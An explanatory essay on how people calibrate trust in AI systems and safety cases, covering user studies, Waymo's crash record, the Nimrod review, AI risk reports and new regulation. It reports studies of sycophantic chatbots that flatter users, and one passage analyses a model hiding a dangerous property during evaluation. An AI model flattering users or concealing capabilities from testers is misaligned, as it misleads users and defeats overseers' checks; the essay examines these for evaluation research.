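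Half of the participants saw a bar chart explaining each score. The charts for the low scores contained mistakes that were evident from the CVs. One chart, for example, counted an applicant's above-average final grade heavily against them. The researchers expected the charts to help people catch the errors. Instead, people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores and, like the verified FinBot's customers, felt that they understood the system better. The experiment tested only one kind of chart, but it suggests that publishing the reasons behind a system may not make users more critical of it. People may be reassured by having an explanation without checking it against the facts.

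### Mistakes that users cannot check

Few people can tell whether a mole is a melanoma. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI's verdicts on 15 photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Each verdict came with a score for how reliable it was and a map of the areas of the photograph that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each verdict and estimated its accuracy, and those who estimated best won a small bonus. There were five sets of 15 photographs, and the AI did better on some sets than on others.

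Participants first read one of five briefings. One had no examples. Three gave examples of the AI's verdicts, which were confident in one briefing, unconfident in another and mixed in the third. The fifth gave the mixed examples and a limitation, which was that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's verdict on the same lesion.

The examples made almost no difference to calibration. Disclosing the limitation made some difference compared with the briefing that had no examples, but only in the case-by-case ratings, and the result depended on how the researchers measured the AI's performance. After they adjusted for differences between participants, the calibration of trust differed between the two groups on three of the six performance measures, and the calibration of estimated accuracy differed on four. People's overall trust in the AI at the end did not differ clearly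 between the briefings.

Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which verdicts were right. They could use the reliability scores and the maps, but those came from the same AI. The researchers also failed to get a dependable statistical model of calibration over time, so the study is weak evidence about how fast people learn. It is better evidence that people learn little from using a system if they never find out about its mistakes.

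Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience mattered more than the briefings, because the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust, while the briefings explained 3%. Part of this gap comes from measuring calibration as the distance between a person's trust rating and the AI's performance. Suppose the AI was right in 50% of one set of cases and 70% of another, and everyone rated their trust at 70. The distances would be 20 and 0, so the set of cases would explain all of the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed any difference. The trust ratings themselves better reflect what people noticed, and the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in those.

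Average trust was 70 out of 100, close to the AI's accuracy on the cases people saw. The researchers suspect that this match was a coincidence. If so, people's trust was calibrated only in the way Ben's was before FinBot's faulty update, and it would not have stayed calibrated if the AI had changed.

### Immediate feedback in a market of good and bad systems

People who get prompt feedback still learn less than one might expect. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds, and paid them for correct answers. In each round, people could answer for themselves or let one of ten AI systems decide, and they learned straight away whether the answer was correct. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people working alone would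 be right about 55% of the time.

The systems changed after every round, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it. They could learn only the proportion of lemons, which stayed the same throughout. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was "high" for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A high label therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a good system, and a low label always meant a lemon.

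| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Decisions that people handed to AI | Extra correct answers in ten rounds, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The third column combines people with and without labels. They relied on AI less when it was worse, as premise 4 requires, but they adjusted far too little. When nine systems in ten were lemons, people still delegated a third of their decisions to AI, and most of those went to systems much worse than a coin toss. People without labels did not get significantly better at guessing the number of lemons over the rounds. Real products are rarely wrong 85% of the time, so customers in a real market would probably find learning even harder.

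The labels changed which systems people chose, but not how many decisions they handed over. The change in choices produced the gains in the last column. This supports premise 3, since people used the evidence in the label to tell systems apart. The gains shrank as lemons became more common, partly because the labels became less informative. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with a high label were lemons, so even a rational participant would have done better deciding alone.

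Erlei and colleagues also gave 30 people complete information in the market with nine lemons, so they could always identify the one good system. They chose it almost every time they used AI, but they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions. Handing over every decision would have given them about five more correct answers in 30 rounds. This is clear evidence that they relied on AI too little, but not necessarily that they trusted it too little, because they may have overrated their own ability or preferred to decide for themselves.

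### When warnings change opinions more than behaviour

People who think poorly of an AI system can still be influenced by it. Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong, and some legislators want chatbots to carry warnings about this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no label, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw the notice and a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

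Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not clearly change how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and repair the relationship.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The effects on trust were tiny. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the smallest effects on trust. These reductions could be due to chance, but the true effects could also be as large as 0.2 standard deviations. The finding about repairing the relationship is more convincing because the estimates were close to zero and did not all point in the same direction.

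Even on the most generous reading, telling users in a warning exactly what the chatbot was doing barely weakened its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. Users also got no feedback that could have corrected them. For example, a person who decides not to apologise may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

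### Waymo's crash record and the question of undertrust

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the best performance records of any AI system that the public uses. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

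These are the company's own calculations, but outsiders have also found a large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage may vary by city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

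The evidence is thinner for the worst crashes. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the earlier count, to March 2026, as 45 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 48 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Waymo could have had only three by chance if its true average were as high as nine. Even with an average of nine, the reduction would be about 80%, so Waymo's advantage in serious crashes is hard to dismiss. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. If human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, roughly the American average, they would have only two or three in the distance Waymo has covered.

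The record also covers only certain kinds of driving. Analysts note that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety hub are for surface streets, not freeways. In November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A car can be much safer than a human driver on the streets of Phoenix and still be dangerous in a freeway construction zone, so passengers should not assume that the 82% figure applies to freeways.

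Waymo's record therefore gives people good reason to trust its cars on mapped city streets. Someone who avoids them there because she believes a human driver would be safer is probably undertrusting them. Someone who doubts that they could handle a snowy country road is not undertrusting them, because the record doesn't cover such roads. A survey about "driverless cars" in general could not distinguish these two people, and its respondents might also be thinking of other companies' cars. Low passenger numbers would not show distrust either, since people also choose taxis by price and waiting time.

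If people trust driverless cars too little, the way they learn about crashes could explain it. A crash has a victim and often a news story, but nobody can identify any of the 841 crashes that were avoided. People who judge by the cases they hear about will learn of nearly all the crashes and almost none of those avoided.

### Why a clean record can mean so little

Passengers could not correct this by taking more rides. Waymo's figures imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for its own cars. Someone who rides ten miles a week for ten years covers 5,200 miles, which gives her about a 2% chance of being in such a crash with human drivers and 0.4% with Waymo. She will most likely avoid one either way, even though the risk is more than five times as high with human drivers.

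If a system has a chance p of failing each time, and the uses are independent, then

P(no failure in n uses) = (1 − p)^n

The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability for a safer system divided by its probability for a riskier one. The table compares three cases. The first and third use invented failure rates.

| What the user sees | Chance with the safer system | Chance with the riskier system | Likelihood ratio |
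|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct answers, when the systems err 5% or 50% of the time | 60% | 0.1% | about 600 |
| Ten years of weekly rides with no injury crash, with Waymo or human drivers | 99.6% | 98.0% | 1.02 |
| Ten years with no catastrophe, when the yearly chance is one in a million or one in 100 | 99.999% | 90.4% | 1.1 |

Ten answers can be enough for a user to learn almost everything about a system that often makes visible mistakes, but in the other two cases she would learn almost nothing in ten years. If she initially thought the third system was equally likely to be the safe one or the dangerous one, ten years without a catastrophe should raise her confidence in its safety from 50% to only about 53%. In practice, those years would probably reassure her much more than that, and they would reassure users of the dangerous system just as much.

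Trust can also be misplaced when errors take time to surface. Suppose a skin-checking app examines 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a melanoma, and wrongly reassures five of those 20. Those five are pleased with the app until the cancer is found, so a survey after a month would count the app's most serious errors as successes. False alarms come to light sooner, because a doctor examines the mole. If the company adjusted the app to please its users, it might produce fewer false alarms but miss more cancers.

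Pooling many people's experience solves part of the problem. A passenger can learn far more about Waymo's injury rate from a count of injuries over 270 million miles than from a lifetime of her own rides, which are too few to measure it. The count is useful only if somebody notices and records the failures and the system stays roughly the same while the evidence accumulates. New software or a move onto freeways can make the old count a poor guide. Frontier models are hard to assess this way because developers replace them long before anyone could count their rarest failures.

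Even pooling comes too late for a catastrophe. If a safety argument puts the chance of 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year, nobody can wait for experience to confirm it, and the first observation that clearly refuted it would be the disaster itself. Smaller failures can give earlier warning if they have the same causes. California acted on the incidents in construction zones without waiting for a count of freeway deaths. But minor incidents are a poor guide to a catastrophe with different causes, and a developer who fixed every one of them might become more confident without reducing the larger risk.

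A user's experience may also be irrelevant to the risk that a safety case addresses. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues concerns whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure. A customer who uses the model every day for spreadsheets and recipes may have excellent reasons to trust it for those tasks, and her trust may have closely followed its performance for years. But she has never tested whether it would help an attacker, so she can only rely on the safety case for that, and on someone else having checked it.

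## How well reviewers and regulators judge safety cases

People who rely on a safety case they can't assess are relying on whoever checked it. Reviewers usually have expertise and documents that the public lacks, but they can still be careless or lack the information needed to catch a mistake. In one well-documented example from British military aviation, the review failed.

### How the Nimrod safety case passed review

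On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The danger came from design flaws that manufacturers had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

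From 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, a defence company, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. The finished case was supposed to show that they had identified and dealt with every hazard that could destroy the aircraft.

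BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct fire, Hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable".

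The project team and QinetiQ relied on what BAE Systems told them, so their agreement that the aircraft was safe added very little, though to an outsider it would have looked as though three organisations had agreed. If each had had an independent 40% chance of overlooking H73, all three would have overlooked it only about 6% of the time. QinetiQ would probably have signed whatever the reports contained, so its signature was almost no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

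Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because manufacturers had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only about 12 years before work on the safety case began. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

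Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his conclusion is plausible because BAE Systems had already listed the hazard, and an attentive reader of its reports could have asked why it was still open. The argument against safety cases is therefore weaker than some accounts suggest. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, says the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave did call the existing system "ineffective and wasteful", but he wanted to improve safety cases and rename them "Risk Cases", and he recommended an independent airworthiness authority. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, credits the review with creating the Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates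 defence aviation.

### Whether careful reviewers find the same errors

The Nimrod's reviewers failed partly because they did not read the documents, but reviewers who do read them can still miss errors. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the team searched three published safety cases for bad reasoning. One was a case that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was a proposal for preserving safety if a single organisation managed all of Europe's air traffic. The third was a case that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years.

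| Safety case | Errors reviewer A found | Errors reviewer B found | Errors both found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Single air traffic organisation | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Swiss waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The table leaves out one supposed error in the Swiss case that the reviewers later agreed was sound reasoning. The fourth column is derived from the others.

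Many of the errors were simple once someone had pointed them out. The case for flying aircraft closer together included four reasons for the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Three were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which does not show that the training would work. The case for a single organisation relied on the claim that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, but it did not cover what might happen when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

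The reviewers' disagreement gives a rough idea of how many errors they both missed. In the case for a single organisation, reviewer B found four of the ten errors (40%) that reviewer A found. If the eight errors B found were also 40% of all the errors, the total would be about 20, six more than the two reviewers found between them. This estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every error was equally easy to find. If some errors were much harder to find than others, both reviewers would tend to miss the same ones, and the true total would probably be higher.

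The figures should be read with some caution. In the case about vertical distance, much of the disagreement arose because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring error, while reviewer B marked it every time. Both air traffic cases were preliminary, and neither reviewer needed expert knowledge of the systems. Greenwell and colleagues also point out that they judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems, since a safe aircraft can have a badly argued safety case.

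They turned their findings into a checklist of 33 fallacies for reviewers. It includes "pseudo-precision", "arguing from ignorance" and relying on a model without showing that it matches the real system. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments would not contain any. The handover of the Nimrod reports suggests that reviewers should not always assume this. A checklist also could not have helped QinetiQ, because it had not opened the reports.

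### Confirmation bias and how to limit it

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and people who set out to argue this tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias. Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, also list starting too late and becoming complacent after past success among the reasons that safety work often gives poor value, and both problems apply to the Nimrod.

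Her remedy is to make companies follow a prescribed process. In a 2014 post titled *NYTimes* on a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that such a process avoids confirmation bias because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. For example, a regulator could require FinBot's bank to run its formula for every combination of risk score and waiting time and hand over all the results. The bank could not then leave out the cautious customer who could wait 40 years and got 32% in shares.

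This would reduce one kind of bias, but probably not all of it. Somebody still has to decide which hazards the process should cover, and engineers can follow its steps carelessly. The Nimrod project team had a safety management plan but did not follow it. Accidents had also exposed the limits of prescribed rules before industries adopted safety cases.

Defenders of safety cases accept that bias is a danger but think a good regulator can counter it. Peter Wilkinson, a former British government regulator of North Sea oil and gas platforms, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the British and Australian systems rely on regulators to challenge each case rigorously. He thinks Leveson paid too little attention to the regulator and too much to the Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed example. He also found no support in published data for her claim that offshore oil and some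 other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

Wilkinson was defending a system he had helped develop, but his point about the regulator is persuasive. The Nimrod had a nominally independent adviser, but nobody challenged its safety case in the way he describes. He also argues that prescribed rules suit some industries better than others. The US Navy can write detailed rules for its nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a few similar classes of vessel. Oil platforms vary too much for this, and many companies run them. Frontier AI models are probably more like the platforms, since they change quickly and their makers use different methods. Regulators can also combine safety cases with some fixed rules, as Britain and Australia do.

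Safety cases could also include more criticism from the start. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that engineers stop after each step of the argument and look for challenges to it. A challenge can be evidence that a claim is false, such as a customer for whom FinBot's formula fails. It can also weaken the link between the evidence and the claim, as when a bank's test customers are all close to retirement. Outside reviewers then examine the finished case. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump, but an illustration cannot show whether engineers who use the method catch more hazards.

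### The missing experiments

Neither side in this debate has much evidence about whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, conclude that the empirical evidence for their value is weak. The main study of whether they work relied on published literature and interviews, and accounts of large projects that used them were "little more than detailed anecdotes". This conclusion is notable because all three researchers work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began.

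The evidence in favour of safety cases consists mostly of people's impressions. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review of the British offshore system, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies to identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views were mixed on whether safety cases improved a company's safety culture. If these impressions are right, the benefits are real, but the public cannot learn from them how often a regulator approves a dangerous system.

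Major accidents are rare, and regulators introduce safety cases alongside other changes, so accident records alone are unlikely to settle the question. Habli and colleagues outline a study that would count the safety problems caused by aircraft software over five years, comparing software backed by a safety case with software backed by a list of hazards or by standard certification documents. They expect a clearer argument to make little difference for ordinary wheel brakes and more for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself around an airport. They doubt that industry would pay for such an expensive study.

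An experiment could test how well reviewers distinguish sound safety cases from flawed ones. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in half of a set of safety cases, give them all to working reviewers, and count how many of each kind the reviewers approve. If they approved 90% of the sound cases and 30% of the flawed ones, a sound case would be three times as likely to be approved as a flawed one. Giving some reviewers the same evidence without the structured argument would show whether the argument helps. Habli and colleagues report finding almost no research that tests the claims made for safety cases, so nobody can currently give a reliable estimate of how strongly a reviewer's approval indicates that a case is sound.

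### What safety cases for frontier AI lack

Safety cases for AI are mostly arguments that a finished model passed its tests. They also fall short of the standards of established safety engineering. In other industries, Feakins and colleagues explain, engineers start by listing hazards and record what they do about each one, from early design until they retire the system. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

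Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. There is too much training data for developers to remove all the relevant knowledge, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so they add further safeguards and record the remaining risk. A reviewer could then question each decision, including the choice not to filter the data more thoroughly, which a test score obtained just before release would not reveal.

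There is also no settled list of the hazards a safety case should cover. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out a chatbot that harms its users by flattering them. Feakins and colleagues ask who should draw such lines, and when a known fault, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal, becomes serious enough to count. Aircraft and car makers have industry standards to help answer such questions, but frontier AI has no comparable standards yet. Without them, a developer could write a sound argument about the hazards it chose, and a reviewer might have no agreed basis for adding others.

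Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could fall into "paper safety", where a document only confirms a decision already made. They acknowledge that the field is new and that its testing is rigorous. Their alternative is a basic sketch that draws on engineering practices whose benefits co-author Habli had found to be poorly tested. Their criticism shows that reviewers of AI currently have less to examine than reviewers of an aircraft would expect. Given Habli's earlier finding, it does not establish that AI safety cases are worse at preventing harm.

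Some properties may be impossible to check from tests alone. *Position* (2026) considers a model that hides a dangerous property during evaluation. Its results would match those of a model without the property, so passing the test is no evidence that the property is absent. This is fully true only if the model hides the property perfectly. If it sometimes revealed the property, it would fail more often than a safe model, and passing would be some evidence of safety. But a reviewer who has only the test results cannot tell how well the model hides the property. Yet the paper argues that laws including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly call for evidence about hidden objectives and loss of control.

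### When verification gives false assurance

Outsiders can check little of what AI companies publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models from 12 developers. Only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed 412 claims from published descriptions and evaluations of models. About 38% were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were. An unsupported claim may still be true, and both results depend on the researchers' scoring methods. Still, they suggest that a reviewer would need more than the public documents.

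Companies often refuse to release more information because of trade secrets, privacy or security. Researchers have therefore developed cryptographic and statistical methods that let a company prove a specific claim about its system without giving outsiders full access. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that these methods rest on unexamined assumptions about how real problems translate into mathematical ones. They find systematic fallacies in this translation and say dishonest companies could exploit them to gain undeserved trust.

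Suppose FinBot's bank proves cryptographically that FinBot gave suitable advice in 99% of 10,000 test cases, and that customers are using the same version. If the bank chose the test cases and included only experienced investors, the proof would still be valid but would provide almost no evidence about the advice cautious customers get. A method meant to hold the bank to account could even make it less accountable, because a regulator who accepted the proof might stop asking to see the test cases, which would have revealed the problem.

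Paris and colleagues want to redesign verification and combine it with non-technical checks. This seems better than abandoning verification, because a proof that customers are using the tested version would still close a loophole. The regulator would only need to choose the test cases, or at least inspect them.

### What regulators receive and what the public can see

Governments have begun to require AI developers to document their safety work. The table summarizes the three main sets of rules for frontier models in Europe and the United States as of early December 2026.

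| Rules | Status | What officials receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | Safety frameworks, a report on each model's risks, and reports of serious incidents | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical incidents and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
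| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and reports on models |

The European model report is the closest of these documents to a safety case, because the developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The public may see only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive details. In the two American states, people can read a developer's plan for managing risks and a report on each model, but neither state's law requires a full safety case.

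California's AI safety law covers less than people expected. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California also has a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors, but no state law requires developers to undergo an audit or meet a particular safety standard before releasing a model. The governor ordered officials to recommend by mid-November whether to make independent checks compulsory. The state's attorney general and a senator have since introduced a bill to slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

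New York is building more capacity to review what companies submit. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state's new AI office opened registration on 10 November, and that a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes plans for a university centre with more than 80 researchers that would evaluate advanced models independently and help the office review safety frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies with revenues above $500 million, the threshold for the law's strictest duties.

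The evidence most useful to lay people may stay secret. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California also keeps individual reports confidential, though it must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Officials have some good reasons for this, since a report could reveal a weakness that attackers might use, and companies may be more candid in private. But Goldman's novice can judge experts more easily by their track records than by their arguments, and these laws let her read a company's argument for its safety framework while the incident reports go to officials.

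### When trust in the reviewer is warranted

Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation can usually do more than any reviewer of frontier AI.

| | Nuclear or aviation regulator | Reviewer of a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A public body, although the industry may fund it through fees | Public offices in the EU and New York, or auditors whom developers choose |
| Access | Can demand documents and inspect plants or factories | The European Commission can demand documents and test models; American states rely mainly on what developers report |
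| Power to refuse | Can withhold the licence or certificate needed to operate | Cannot withhold approval, since developers don't need it to release a model; the Commission can later ask for changes or withdrawal |

These powers help only if the regulator has accurate information. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved. A regulator that can refuse approval can still approve a dangerous system if it relies on the manufacturer to explain how the system works.

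AI regulators depend on developers even more, because developers have most of the expertise and computing power. Regulators also have less influence over releases. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to stop a release automatically if a model failed independent safety tests, according to 張. If a company can release a model after a reviewer rejects it, people cannot assume that a released model passed.

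Public trust in a reviewer is warranted when an unsafe system would probably fail the review, and when failure would keep the system off the market or at least become public. The reviewer needs enough access and skill to find flaws, and enough independence to report them. QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod did not meet this standard because nobody at QinetiQ had read the reports. A developer's internal critics might find every flaw, but their review would give the public no reason for trust if managers could secretly overrule them.

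An airline regulator meets this standard if it keeps most unsafe aircraft on the ground, even for passengers who have never heard of it. Registration in New York cannot do the same for AI, because every large frontier developer must register, whether or not its models are safe. The European Commission comes closer, since it can demand evidence and test models itself. But it does not approve models before release, so if it takes no action against a model, customers may not know whether the Commission was satisfied with it or has not examined it.

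## Communicating a safety case to the public and to regulators

Customers can learn little from a regulator's silence, so they need to know what a developer has shown and who has checked it. Companies usually write safety statements to increase trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks is the wrong aim. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she calls trustworthiness "more important than trust" and says that people should match their trust to it. The World Economic Forum's *6 ways tech can earn our trust* (2017) quotes her advice that anyone who wants to restore trust should be trustworthy and then give others good evidence of it.

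O'Neill also sets four requirements for the information itself, listed in the You On AI Field Guide's *Onora O'Neill*. It should be accessible (people who need it can get it), intelligible (they can follow it without specialist training), usable (it helps with a decision they face) and assessable (they can judge it). FinBot's notice was accessible and easy to read, but a customer could neither use it to decide how much to invest nor assess the proof behind it.

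Few customers will assess a safety case themselves. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, for example, has 186 pages, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But if a safety case is detailed enough for a single researcher to find a mistake, she can protect thousands of people who never read it by publicising the mistake.

User ratings are a poor basis for trust in chatbots. O'Neill (2019), in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, accepts ratings as a basis for trust only if a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. Chatbot ratings usually meet neither condition, since the people who rate chatbots may not be typical and developers keep changing the models. Experts are better placed than users to assess these systems, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the science behind outside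 evaluations of AI and about the evaluators' independence.

### What lay behind "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers several possible catastrophes. In one, AI could automate scientific research so fast that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or an AI with dangerous goals could use this ability to cause great harm. Anthropic concluded that the "risk of a catastrophe under this threat model is very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, because the model was not capable enough.

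Anthropic's automated tests gave limited support for the claim that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability of an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that ability, but the model scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

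METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument at Anthropic's invitation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five people in the survey at first gave answers other than "unlikely". After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the model fell short, but the fifth never answered the question directly. "Unlikely" was also the most sceptical answer available, and it meant any chance below 50%, so it covered estimates as far apart as 45% and one in a thousand.

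METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. But in the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

### A version for the public

After METR's review came out in May 2026, Anthropic could have told the public something like this:

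> We think there is very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 will cause a catastrophe by taking over scientific research from people. Our main reason is that the model does not seem able to do the job of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Of the 16 technical staff we asked, 15 thought it had less than an even chance of being able to do so within three months, though four of those 15 had first answered differently. The other did not answer directly. We can no longer settle the question with automatic tests, because the model does too well on them. This statement covers Opus 4.6 and our weaker models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. It does not cover other dangers, such as hacking or wrong medical advice. We could be wrong, and nobody has calculated how likely that is. METR, an outside organisation, agreed with our conclusion but thought our published evidence was too weak to support it. We could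 have stopped METR from publishing its review, and it had no power to block the model's release. We will withdraw this statement if Opus 4.6 completes most of a set of week-long research projects without help, in our tests or anyone else's.

The second paragraph replaces a verdict with the evidence for it. A reader who knows nothing about AI can see that 16 employees are a small group with a stake in the answer, but she could not have worked that out from the original phrase, "capability limitations".

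The third paragraph is there because people tend to assume an assurance covers whatever worries them, as some did with the verified password manager. Dates and model names matter for the same reason. Anthropic now has much stronger models than Opus 4.6, and someone who reads the February statement today might assume it covers those models too.

The fourth paragraph gives no probability of error because neither Anthropic nor METR estimated one. It also separates METR's view of the conclusion from its view of the argument. "METR agreed that the risk is very low" would be true, but most readers would take it to mean that Anthropic had proved its case.

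The last paragraph is a commitment Anthropic has not made. In the original, Anthropic said only that its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive if it became less confident about Opus 4.6. Staff in the survey had named week-long, loosely defined tasks as a main weakness of the model, so success at such tasks would be a natural reason to withdraw the claim. Outsiders could check that condition, unlike the company's confidence.

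### A version for a regulator

A regulator needs to be able to challenge each step separately, so the statement becomes a list of claims and attachments:

1. Ability: Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate Anthropic's AI research. METR agrees.
2. Step from ability to risk: if it cannot do this, the risk from automated research in every field is very low. METR is uncertain about this step.
3. Evidence: all test scores and pass marks, the wording of the survey, everyone's first answers, and a record of the follow-up conversations.
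4. Scope: Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. The claim covers both the risk that Anthropic adds and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.
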